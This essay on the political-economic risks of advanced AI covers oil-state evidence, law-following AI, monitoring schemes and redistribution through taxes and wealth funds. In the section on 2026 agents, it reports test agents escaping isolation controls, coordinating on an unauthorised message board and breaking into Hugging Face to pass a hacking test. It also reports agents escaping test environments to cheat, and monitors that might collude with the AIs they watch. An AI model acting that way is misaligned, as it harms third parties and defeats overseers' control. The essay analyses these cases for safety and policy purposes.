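In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) also warns that rich families might stop needing markets at all, an outcome he considers unlikely but catastrophic. A family that owns a car factory now pays tax on its profits, its workers' wages and the things it buys. If it converted the factory to make robots, and the robots grew its food and built its houses, there would be no sales or wages to tax. The family would need nobody outside the household, whereas a feudal lord needed his peasants and lived among his steward, clerk and blacksmith.

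A government could still tax the family's land or robots, so the harder problem is making powerful people pay. Few families could make their own advanced chips, and most would want someone to protect them from better-armed neighbours, so complete withdrawal seems a long way off.

Carvalho has better evidence that AI makes protest harder. He cites research that found local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. He also expects the companies that pay most of the taxes to gain a say in how governments spend the money.

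### What happened in oil states

A rentier state relies on income from resources such as oil, so it depends little on taxing its people's work. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, gives three conditions for such income: it comes from abroad, takes little work to produce and goes mainly to the government. If rentier states neglect or oppress their people more than other states do, that is some evidence that states might treat people worse if AI made their work unnecessary.

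In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and tested whether fuel exports, as a share of the economy, predicted the score five years later. He allowed for income, religion, earlier democracy and OECD membership. A country as dependent on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower because of its oil. Exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This supports the theory, since farming employs many more people for the same export earnings.

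His model implies that oil does more harm in poor countries. The table shows its predictions for a country of 20 million people with no oil exports that finds a field producing $10 billion of oil a year.

| Income per person before the discovery | Predicted change in democracy score after five years |
|---|---|
| $800 | −0.93 |
| $1,720 | −0.54 |
| $8,000 | −0.16 |

A serious weakness of these results is that the Gulf monarchies were autocracies before they had oil, so their difference from Denmark may be due to their history rather than to oil. Ross reports in a footnote that when he compared each country only with its own past to avoid this problem, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect. But that test might miss a real effect, because his data cover only 27 years, a short time for a political system to change.

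In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used a much longer record, covering 168 countries from 1800 to 2006, to test whether countries became less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. They found no such tendency, and in many of their tests greater reliance was associated with more democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, also looked at changes over time and found no robust long-run effect of oil income on democracy, civil liberties or political rights.

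Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm appears in Haber and Menaldo's own data from about 1980 onward. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Then governments nationalised the industry and collected it themselves. If Ross and Andersen are right, the effect of AI income on states would depend heavily on who receives it. A government that owned the AIs would resemble a modern oil state. One that had to tax private AI companies would be less independent, though it might come to depend on those companies instead of its people.

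A country's level of democracy is also an imperfect guide to how its people live. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where most people stayed very poor.

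Rulers who don't need their people's taxes may still look after them. Eibl and Hertog think this depends largely on whether the rulers fear for their own survival. Sultan Qaboos of Oman took power in 1970 during a rebellion, so he had good reason to win people over. Oman is therefore weaker evidence of rulers' kindness than it first appears, and AI could remove the kind of threat he faced.

Qatar is closer still to an economy that doesn't need its citizens' work. Only about one resident in ten is a citizen, and foreigners do nearly all the work outside government. Citizens live well on public jobs and benefits, while the foreign workers have far fewer rights. Citizenship has protected people there better than being useful to the economy has. But citizens also staff the army and the ministries, and many have family ties to the people in charge, so they still have some power.

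Norway is the most encouraging example. When it found oil in the late 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials and a free press. Its public investment fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

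Institutions built before oil money arrives can evidently control it, as Norway's have. But Norway's government still gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil, and it needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, courts and army. No government has ever been able to do without its population, so we can learn from oil states how governments treat people they need less, but not how they would treat people they didn't need at all.

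### Why protection might last

The best-developed criticism of the paper is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes. It accepts that governments would have less reason to serve people whose work had no value. But it argues that, if AIs do what their owners want, power would pass to a small group of people rather than to AIs. The leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies could ask truthful AIs whether they were about to lose control, and there are few enough of them to agree on a response. It guesses that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AIs is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by AIs that don't do what people want.

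That is a good reply to the claim that all of humanity would lose power, but someone without shares or political office could be just as poor under a few powerful people as under AIs.

The notes also point out that people start out owning the capital, and that governments could tax AIs' income at more than 50%. In the earlier example with 30% returns, AIs' wealth grew by 28.5% a year and people's by 15%. A 50% tax on the AIs' returns would cut their growth to about 14%, so people would keep their share even before they received any of the tax. This depends on governments still being willing and able to collect the tax.

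States might keep protecting people out of habit. Someone has to take the trouble to abolish an election or close a court, and most officials follow the rules they inherited. Retired people do no paid work, yet rich countries spend roughly 8% of their national income on public pensions. Pensioners vote, and workers expect to retire one day, so both groups defend the system. In an economy without human work, everyone would be in the pensioners' position and no workers would be paying in. States can also end commitments they inherited, as India did when it abolished the pensions of its former princes.

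AI could also help citizens if each person had one that read new laws, explained what they would cost and argued for that person's interests. Kulveit and colleagues suggest something similar. Such an adviser would be most useful while votes still count. Once they don't, a person whose AI proved that the government had robbed them would still need someone willing to return the money, and whether they got it back would depend partly on how AI police and courts behave.

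Rulers may protect people whose work they do not need because they care about them. Even a ruler who cares only slightly will pay for this in a rich economy, where it is more affordable than in a poor one. But rulers get replaced. If each rules for ten years and has a 90% chance of caring enough, the chance that every ruler over 80 years will care enough is about 43%. Elections improve those odds by letting people remove a ruler who does not.

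The notes also argue that people could deal with the problem as it appears, since it would develop slowly and they could use AI to study it. This is reasonable as long as they act early, because the evidence of danger will be clearest when people have already lost much of their ability to strike, vote or revolt. The notes also describe how a warning might fail. With about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms competing for customers, people might choose AIs that flatter them and play down the risk.

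### Competition between countries

Competition between countries used to help ordinary people. A government that wanted a large army and modern factories needed soldiers willing to fight and workers who could read. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who thought this need was a main reason states gave people more rights. They also cite MacInnes and colleagues (2024), who argue that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people. If robots do the fighting and the work, the same competition could discourage governments from spending on people.

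Drago and Laine warn that a country that taxed AI companies to give everyone an income could fall behind one that didn't. How far it would fall behind depends on how rich it is at the start. Suppose two equal countries would each grow by 30% a year if they reinvested everything. One spends $30,000 a year on each person and reinvests the rest, while the other spends nothing on its people.

| Output per person when the spending starts | Share spent on people at first | Most it could ever fall behind | Equivalent delay |
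|---|---|---|---|
| $90,000 | 33% | 33% | about a year and a half |
| $900,000 | 3.3% | 3.3% | about 7 weeks |
| $9 million | 0.33% | 0.33% | about 5 days |

The gap stops growing because $30,000 becomes a shrinking share of output. The first row is close to American output per person today, but people still earn most of their own living at that level, so the government wouldn't have to pay for all of it. By the time machines did nearly all the work, the economy would probably be much larger. A country would be very unlikely to lose a war because its economy was 3.3% smaller than its rival's.

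This calculation assumes that the cost of living stays the same. If land and energy prices rise along with total wealth, looking after people might always take 3.3% of output. The country would then grow by 29% a year instead of 30%, and after 50 years it would be about 32% smaller than its rival. Growth also can't reduce some physical needs, such as land for food. At 740 square metres of wheat per person, feeding eight billion people takes about 4% of the world's land.

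A seven-week delay could also matter a great deal in a fast takeoff, if the first country to reach some level of AI could then dominate the others. A government that believed this might cut all spending it didn't need for the race, and restore that spending only if it won.

Keeping humans in control could cost a country far more than paying for their food and housing. Suppose it required human approval for every important decision, and this halved its annual growth from 30% to 15%. After ten years, its economy would be less than a third the size of a rival's that started out equal and kept growing at 30%. Governments under pressure would therefore be more likely to give up human control than to stop paying for food and housing, so people might keep their incomes for years after losing the power to defend them.

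Agreements could reduce the pressure on states to undercut each other's taxes. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large companies, though the United States later won exemptions for its own multinationals. Carvalho expects AI companies to be especially good at avoiding tax, because they can place their patents and software in a tax haven and charge their own branches abroad for using them. A minimum tax would have to cover such payments to have much effect.

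*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is optimistic about such agreements because few countries lead in AI and they will deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose a country gains 10 units by breaking an agreement, but loses 2 units in every later year as the others retaliate. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, those later losses are worth 38 units today, so the country does better to keep the agreement. But if breaking it would let the country dominate the others for good, they could never retaliate, and the country would gain by breaking it.

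Foreign governments can check fairly easily whether a state keeps a promise to spend money on its people, since they can see whether pensions arrive and hospitals are open. They would find it much harder to check whether a general or a minister makes decisions or just signs what an AI has written. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's role to work mostly as stopgaps, because people gain more by evading a limit when it costs more wealth. If only some countries accepted such limits, the countries with the strongest economies might be those where people had the least power.

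## Could AI systems be made to uphold human claims?

Once AIs can outmatch human police, the officers who carry out court orders will have to be AIs too. People could train these AIs to obey the law, set some AIs to watch others, or give each property owner an AI that works only for them. All three approaches depend on AIs reliably doing what their makers intend.

### AIs that refuse illegal orders

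Suppose the head of a pension company tells his AI to move a retired teacher's savings into his own account and falsify the records. An AI that was merely loyal would obey if it expected him to get away with the theft. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, call such an AI a henchman. They propose building law-following AIs instead, which work for their owners but refuse to break the law for them.

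O'Keefe and colleagues think that because current models can read statutes and court rulings, engineers don't have to translate each law into computer code, as legal scholars used to assume they would. The pension company's AI might predict how a court would judge the transfer, and refuse if the court would probably call it theft. When predicting, it would have to ignore some ways of winning, such as bribing the judge or hiding the evidence. O'Keefe and colleagues haven't settled which laws should bind AIs, but they put the central parts of criminal and constitutional law first.

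The proposal for law-following AI gives AIs legal duties without rights, whereas Salib and Goldstein start by giving them rights. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report the objection that a court could hardly try an AI fairly without allowing it a lawyer or an appeal. They also mention property rights for AIs as a possible alternative if nobody builds law-following AIs in time.

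The case for law-following AI is strongest in government. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. In the United States the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI warden did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the AI is not a legal person, the medical staff were deceived, and the state may be immune. Fear of punishment wouldn't restrain the AI either, so O'Keefe and colleagues want governments to test whether an AI obeys the law before giving it a job like the warden's.

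The tests would have to be strict, because copies of an AI tend to fail together. Suppose an illegal seizure of land needs the help of 20 officials, each with a 70% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 agree is about 0.08%. Twenty copies of one AI would probably all make the same decision. Even if training cut the AI's chance of obeying to 1%, the seizure would be more than ten times as likely to succeed as with human officials. Real officials influence each other, so the true gap is smaller, but a state that replaced them with a single model would need it to be far more law-abiding than each of them was.

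### What AI agents did in 2026

Some AI companies already instruct their agents to follow the law. But AI agents don't always respect other people's property, as an incident in July 2026 showed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models in a cybersecurity test got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that they got into other outside systems, including those of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

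The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR's independent review found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days to get past a common test of hacking ability.

OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards, and the model mainly responsible was for internal use only. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often an AI would steal from a customer in ordinary office work. We also can't calculate a rate of theft from the number of agents involved, because we don't know how many had the opportunity and did not steal.

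The agents broke into Hugging Face in pursuit of another goal, and didn't need any hostility towards the company or desire to own its property. A future AI might treat a family's field in the same way if it wanted the land for solar panels. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI traced the behaviour back more than two months and called it a failure of alignment as much as of security, meaning that the models' aims were part of the problem.

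Other companies have had similar trouble. Anthropic reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security alone won't prevent such incidents as agents become more capable. This is good evidence against assuming that future AIs will respect property without better training, though it doesn't mean they will all steal.

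### AIs that watch other AIs

People will eventually be unable to judge by themselves whether a very capable AI is behaving well. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore point to proposals in which trusted AIs monitor untrusted ones. For example, a powerful AI at a bank might prepare each payment, and a weaker, well-tested AI might check it against the customer's instructions. The bank would hold suspicious payments until a person approved them.

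If the weaker AI detects half of all illegal payments, a thief who needs ten payments would escape detection only about once in 1,000 attempts, but one who needs a single payment would escape half the time. Such monitoring is much better at stopping slow theft than at stopping a sudden seizure.

Someone must also act on a warning. Axios reports that on June 27, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but decided they didn't need to stop the test.

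The message board also shows a risk of using AIs to police AIs. If hundreds of agents can cooperate in breaking a rule, a monitor might join them instead of reporting them, especially if it is a copy of the AI it watches. Monitors from several developers, trained in different ways, would be less likely to join.

AIs could also enforce the law by refusing to deal with lawbreakers. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that government AIs might trade only with agents certified to have passed a test of obedience to law, and that chips could be designed to run only certified agents. An AI that stole a factory might then be unable to buy electricity for it or run more copies of itself. This would work only if certified AIs controlled most of what the thief needed and nobody could forge the certificates.

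### Who writes the rules

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks today's legal order might survive by default. AI companies publish specifications of how their models should behave. He expects these to keep containing roughly the instructions an employer would give a good remote worker, such as to serve customers well, obey national law and defer to the board. AI might go from remote worker to superintelligence too quickly for anyone to change this approach. Superintelligences would then follow existing law, and money could keep its value. He presents this as one possibility among several, and says nobody would get anything if AIs had the wrong aims.

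Critics reply that models which cheat at programming tasks have not absorbed their specifications. Alexander agrees that current models follow them imperfectly. But he argues that people will survive only if someone solves that problem, and he sees no reason why specifications would be harder to get right than another method. This is a fair answer to people who hope that AIs will turn out to be good by nature, but it doesn't show that anyone will succeed.

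Whoever controls a specification could rewrite it. Alexander thinks a chief executive would find it very hard to make an AI loyal only to himself. He would have to replace his safety team with people who were obedient and extremely competent, then retrain every important model over several months without anyone alerting the government. Alexander compares him to the head of a hospital who wants the hospital to poison the 1% of patients he dislikes. Critics answer that the executive could take a series of steps that each looked harmless, for example by first keeping the power to publish new versions of the specification. A whole company might also agree to favour itself over everyone else.

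Alexander accepts that a group of business and government leaders might take control together, but he expects them to preserve money, partly because they would already be rich. Being rich would give them a reason to protect their own fortunes, but not other people's property, such as a retired teacher's flat.

A specification that forbids an AI to steal doesn't require it to stop a thief. Critics point out that under OpenAI's specification, models should not act as enforcers of law or morality, for instance by reporting wrongdoing. That rule is sensible for an office assistant, but an AI police officer would need a different one.

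Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, object that companies choose the principles behind their models with little public input. They prefer to start from law, because people in a democracy can see who the lawmakers are and vote them out. They treat obeying the law as only a minimum standard of good behaviour, since an AI can do harm without breaking any law.

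Governments can also change the law. An AI that followed the law would have paid the Indian princes' pensions in 1970 and stopped when India amended its constitution in 1971. Such an AI would protect owners from an official who ignored the constitution, but a large enough majority could still amend it to remove their claims.

Judges would also gain a lot of power. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that one judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following AI at once, and suggest that a randomly chosen panel of judges should hear such cases first. If 5% of judges would accept a bad argument for taking people's land, someone who could choose the judge would only have to find one of them. With three judges chosen at random, the chance that at least two would accept the argument is about 0.7%.

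An AI also needs a way to determine which country's law to follow. Kolt and colleagues list several candidates: the country where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is, and where the people it affects live. An AI with servers in one country might manage land in another. If the first country allowed expropriation without payment and the second did not, the landowner would be protected only if the AI followed the second country's law.

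Even good laws could hurt small owners if AIs enforced them perfectly. O'Keefe and colleagues note in their workshop report that people often dislike perfect enforcement of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. A family might lose its house over a tax bill that a human clerk would have given it another month to pay. So legislators would have to decide in advance how much leniency AIs should show.

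### Losing property lawfully

An AI could obey every law and still end up with a family's land by persuading them to sell it cheaply. Suppose someone receives one tempting but ruinous offer a day and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of accepting each. Over 50 years, the chance of accepting at least one is about 84%.

| Protection | Chance of at least one ruinous deal in 50 years |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
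| A waiting period in which people cancel 90% of such deals | 17% |
| An adviser that stops 99% of them | 2% |
| Both | 0.2% |

The last row assumes that the two protections fail independently. A persuasive AI might get past both with the same argument.

Courts can already cancel a contract that one side obtained by fraud or an important false statement. O'Keefe and colleagues would also let people cancel bad deals that a lawless AI had talked them into. Neither rule would help someone if a law-abiding AI talked them into a bad deal by telling only the truth.

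That person would need an AI of their own to read the contract and advise them. Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has long dealt with agents who exceed their authority. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues against simply applying this law to AIs, because they are software, but treats it as a guide to the harms that AI designers should prevent.

One such harm comes from an adviser that secretly works for someone else. Lawyers and trustees have fiduciary duties, which require them to put their clients' interests before their own. Participants in the 2025 workshop overwhelmingly agreed that the usual reasons for imposing these duties also apply to AI chatbots. The law could impose these duties on the company that provides the adviser or on the AI itself. If a company's AI then advised a family to sell their field to the company's parent firm at half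 its value, the family could sue for the difference. But the duty would bind only the family's own adviser, so the buyer's AI could still bargain as hard as the law allowed.

Small owners might also have worse AI advisers. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites early research in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. If AIs come to negotiate constantly, even a small disadvantage adds up. Someone who lost 0.1% of their wealth in each of 1,000 deals would have about 37% left. A public adviser as good as the best private ones would help, if the state could afford it and didn't use it against its citizens.

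A cooling-off period gives people time to change their minds. European consumers, for example, can cancel most online purchases within 14 days, although this right doesn't cover the sale of a house. A longer period for homes and life savings would protect people from hasty decisions. It would protect them less from an AI that kept trying to persuade them throughout, unless the law also barred the AI from contacting them.

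The strongest protection is to make some property inalienable, meaning that its owner can't sell it, give it away or pledge it for a loan. From 1887, the United States divided Native American reservations into family plots that owners at first could not sell. By a common estimate, as these limits ended, the families lost about 27 million acres by 1934, or about two-thirds of the land in the plots. Many lost it through sales and unpaid taxes, and some through fraud. AIs that negotiated better than any land dealer could cause similar losses much faster.

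But people who can't sell a field also can't move their money into something better. The value of a shopping centre may collapse as AI changes the economy, and a ban on selling would force its owner to keep it. A fund could avoid this problem by buying and selling assets while its members kept shares they could never sell. Its managers would then need fiduciary duties of their own. A legislature could also lift the ban, as Congress did for many Native American plots before the original term ended.

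### What governments can compel today

Current laws mainly regulate the companies that build AIs. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company that makes general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also inspect a model and order the company to withdraw it from the market.

American states have weaker powers. California requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York has a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, while California's maximum penalty per violation would equal about ten minutes of revenue.

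Kolt and colleagues see some support for their approach in these two state laws, which mention AI conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. But California counts a loss of property as catastrophic only if it exceeds $1 billion in a single incident. If an AI stole $100,000 from each of 5,000 families, the total loss would be $500 million, too little to qualify. The families could still sue the company under ordinary law if they could prove what its AI had done.

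None of these laws requires a developer to prove that its AI obeys property law before releasing it. They also work only while there is a company to fine. An AI that no one owns could break California's laws without any company having to pay. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) makes the related point that AI agents will in practice either comply with the law or break it, whatever their legal status.

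### Keeping AI markets apart

Governments could also limit how far AIs reach into the markets people depend on. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto call markets in which AIs trade with each other a "sandbox economy". Such an economy is permeable if events inside it easily affect the human economy, and vice versa. They expect a large and highly permeable one to emerge on the present course, without anyone planning it.

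Their main worry about permeability is that a crisis could spread. In the "flash crash" of 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes, and automated trading is thought to have caused it. AIs trading among themselves could start a similar crash before any person noticed. Someone who had to sell shares that day to pay the rent could lose a good part of their savings.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving AIs their own currency and having people oversee its exchange for ordinary money. Although the researchers don't propose this use, such a currency might also help people keep their land. Suppose AIs earn the equivalent of $10 trillion a year in their own market but can exchange only $10 billion of it for dollars. If sellers of land accept only dollars, AIs can spend at most $10 billion a year on it, however rich they become.

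The limit that protects people would also make it harder for them to invest in the AIs' market and share in its growth. Some sellers would try to get around it. A farmer might sell a field for ten times the usual price in AI currency if he could spend the money on medical care from an AI. The AIs would then get the field without converting any currency.

A complete barrier between the human and AI economies would be useless, because people benefit from AIs only if goods and services can cross it. No single company or country can decide how permeable the barrier is. If one country kept AIs out of its land market and its neighbour let them in, investment would flow to the neighbour, and the first country would come under pressure to open up. Tomašev and colleagues therefore see a separate AI economy as a problem of collective action. This gives people a reason to agree on the rules before AIs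 own much of what is for sale.

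## How could people who own little be given a share?

Honest courts and law-abiding AIs can protect only the claims people already have, so they can't help someone who owns nothing and whose work nobody wants. A state could give that person a claim by taxing the owners of machines and distributing the money, by giving out shares, or by setting aside land and energy that richer buyers can't bid for. Even a state willing and able to do this would have to find wealth it could tax without driving it abroad, and keep payments in line with the price of food and housing.

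### The size of the bill

Paying 8 billion people $10,000 a year would cost $80 trillion, about two-thirds of what the world now produces annually. A fund that earned 5% a year and paid out all its earnings would need $1,600 trillion in assets. The world's households own very roughly $500 trillion, so even a fund that held all their wealth would be less than a third of the required size.

Growth could close the gap. How long it would take depends on how much of the world's wealth the fund owned.

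| Fund's share of world wealth | World wealth needed | Years at 3% growth | Years at 10% | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,600 trillion | 39 | 12 | 4 |
| 50% | $3,200 trillion | 63 | 19 | 7 |
| 10% | $16,000 trillion | 117 | 36 | 13 |

These figures assume that population and living costs stay the same. A smaller payment would be much closer to affordable. Paying everyone $1,000 a year would take $160 trillion, about a third of today's wealth. For each person, $1,000 a year is $2.74 a day, more than most people in the Democratic Republic of Congo had to live on in 2024.

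Higher returns would also help. With a 30% annual return, a fund of $267 trillion could pay everyone $10,000 a year. But if it paid out its whole return, it would never grow, and after a decade or two it would be a tiny part of a much larger economy.

### What is worth taxing

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares the main proposals in a simple model. In the model, production needs physical capital, including chips and robots, and thinking, which people or AI software can supply. Neither is much use without the other. As long as some essential tasks need human thinking, the supply of people limits production and wages keep a stable share of income. Once software can do all the thinking, anyone can copy it onto whatever hardware exists. Hardware then limits production, and its owners end up with nearly all the income.

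The model therefore favours policies that reach the owners of hardware. In the table, each tax pays for an equal cash income for everyone.

| Policy | Long-run effect while people still do some essential tasks | Long-run effect once AI can do every task |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares in capital for everyone | Ownership and income become more equal | The same, and ownership then decides almost all income |
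| Tax on capital, including chips and robots | Income becomes more equal, ownership doesn't | The same, if payments rise with capital income |
| Permits to build chips and robots | As for the capital tax | As for the capital tax |
| Tax on land or energy | Income becomes somewhat more equal | Income becomes somewhat more equal |
| Tax on consumption | Income becomes somewhat more equal | The same, but it misses what AIs use for their own purposes |
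| Tax on the use of AI software | Almost none | Almost none |

The tax on AI software is often called a token tax because it charges for each fragment of text a model processes. It would work well at first, since a handful of companies own the best models, but it would raise less as software became plentiful and earned a smaller share of national income. If that share fell from 20% to 1%, the revenue from a 50% tax would fall from 10% of national income to 0.5%. This decline depends on competition, because a company that kept the only excellent model to itself could keep charging for it, and the tax would keep raising money.

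Growiec and colleagues also consider a future in which AIs keep what they earn and build up machines of their own. Taxes on human owners would then reach a shrinking part of the economy. They warn that two economies on one planet may conflict over energy, land and minerals, and that AIs strong enough to win might stop respecting human property. Human incomes would then be whatever the AIs chose, "potentially at zero", and none of the policies in the table would matter. An AI economy entirely in space might avoid the conflict, but they mention this only in a footnote and don't seem to count on it.

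### Taxing capital that can leave

Trammell and Patel argue for a progressive global tax on capital. At today's values, an average rate of 2% would raise about $10 trillion a year, or $1,250 per person. Raising $10,000 per person would take a rate of 16%. Owners could pay that out of their returns if they earned 30% a year, but if they earned 5% they would eventually have to sell assets.

The tax would slow growth more than it would today, because in an automated economy growth depends on how much people reinvest. Suppose capital earns 30% and its owners reinvest four-fifths of what they keep, so their wealth grows by 24% a year. If the state takes a third of the returns and gives it to people who spend it all, growth falls to 16%. After ten years the economy is 4.4 times its original size instead of 8.6 times. A society that rich could easily bear the loss, but a country whose neighbours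 didn't tax capital would fall well behind them.

Capital would also leave a country that taxed it more heavily than others did. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of machinery in two countries. If one country raises its tax and the investor reinvests all returns in the other, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the machinery after about eight years at a 5% return, a year and a half at 30%, or seven months at 100%. Leaving is easier with equipment that wears out quickly, because the owner only has to stop replacing it. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value a year. Robot factories also don't need a skilled local workforce, so they could go almost anywhere, including international waters.

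Governments can punish tax havens. In 2010 the United States threatened a 30% tax on American payments to foreign banks that hid American accounts, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. The threat worked because Switzerland's economy was small. Trammell and Patel fear that a haven full of robots could soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it. They see only a tenuous hope that AI might make treaties easier to monitor and enforce.

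Other taxes would be harder to avoid or would do less harm to saving. Inheritance is a good target because about half of what people leave to their heirs is money they meant to spend before they died. Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances and add to small ones, perhaps with a grant to every newborn. But trusts, companies and AIs don't die, so an inheritance tax wouldn't apply to what they own.

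A flat tax on consumption doesn't discourage saving, but it takes little from people who save almost everything. An owner who earns $1 billion and spends $10 million would pay $2 million under a 20% tax, or 0.2% of her income. A family that spends all its income would pay about 17%. Equal payments to everyone would more than offset the family's tax, but the owner's fortune would keep growing faster than anyone else's. Trammell and Patel suggest that the law could also require rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American foundations must. Some would surely try to pass off investments as spending.

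### Public wealth funds

In 2026 the AI developer OpenAI called for a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The Next Web (2026) reports that AI companies would provide part of the starting money, though Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, notes that the plan doesn't specify how best to finance the fund. OpenAI describes the ideas as "early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence age* (2026).

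Gardels reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that companies above a certain value should give a fund shares worth 2.5% of their value each year. If the fund never sold any, it would own 22% of such a company after ten years and just over half after 28.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest American AI companies, which they would pay in stock to a sovereign wealth fund (Common Dreams, *Sanders Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Would Give US Public 'Direct Ownership Stake'*). Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, an essay against such funds, estimates that the stock would be worth $7 trillion. That is about $20,600 per American, and a 5% return would pay each of them roughly $1,030 a year.

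Payment in shares suits young companies that are valuable but short of cash, but it exposes the public to the risk that the shares collapse in value. Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have struggled to make a profit. A fund with a wide mix of shares, as OpenAI proposes, would be safer. A government that owned half of every AI company would have a financial reason to regulate them lightly.

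Alaska has had a fund of this kind for 50 years. It invests part of the state's oil revenue and was worth $86.3 billion in early 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026). The state may draw 5% of the fund's average value each year, and this draw now supplies more than 60% of the state's unrestricted general revenue (Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, 2026).

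Residents receive much less of it. KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reports that the governor proposed a dividend of about $3,900 for 2025, but lawmakers approved $1,000, the smallest in the state's history after adjusting for inflation. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) lists the 2026 dividend as $1,200, including a one-off $200 for energy costs. With just over 600,000 recipients, a $1,000 dividend uses roughly a sixth of the yearly draw, and most of the rest pays for public services. Alaskans can't sue for more, because the state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the dividend needs the legislature's approval every year, like other spending. So the fund has been far more secure than the payments from it, even in a democracy whose voters like the dividend.

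Norway's fund is much larger. Habertürk's *Norveç Varlık Fonu 30 milyar dolar kaybetti* (2026) gives its value on September 30, 2026 as 22,014 billion kroner, or about $2.35 trillion. Norway had 5.63 million people in the spring, according to Statistics Norway's *Population*, so the fund holds about $417,000 for each of them. Norwegian governments aim to spend about 3% of the fund a year, or about $12,500 per person, through the ordinary budget instead of sending people cheques.

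Someone living on such a fund would also need protection from bad years. Norway's fund returned 9.4% in the first half of 2026 (Norges Bank Investment Management, 2026), then lost nearly $30 billion on its investments in the third quarter, or about $5,300 per Norwegian. Giving all 8 billion people as much as Norway's fund holds per Norwegian would take more than $3,300 trillion. Norway could build up that much per person because it had a lot of oil and few people.

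### Shares that people can't sell

A state could instead give each person their own shares, an idea known as universal basic capital. Growiec and colleagues favour it because it changes who owns capital and not just who gets the income from it. That income also grows with the capital stock, so no parliament has to vote to raise it.

The shares have to be impossible to sell or accumulate, or the rich will soon own them again. From 1992 Russia gave nearly all its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply or put them into funds that collapsed, and a small number of buyers gained control of valuable firms.

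Starting with newborns would spread the cost over time. An endowment of $200,000 pays $10,000 a year at a 5% return. Giving one to each of the roughly 130 million children born each year would cost $26 trillion a year, a little over a fifth of world output. Adults who already had no income would get nothing, and later generations would need new endowments unless each endowment returned to the fund when its owner died.

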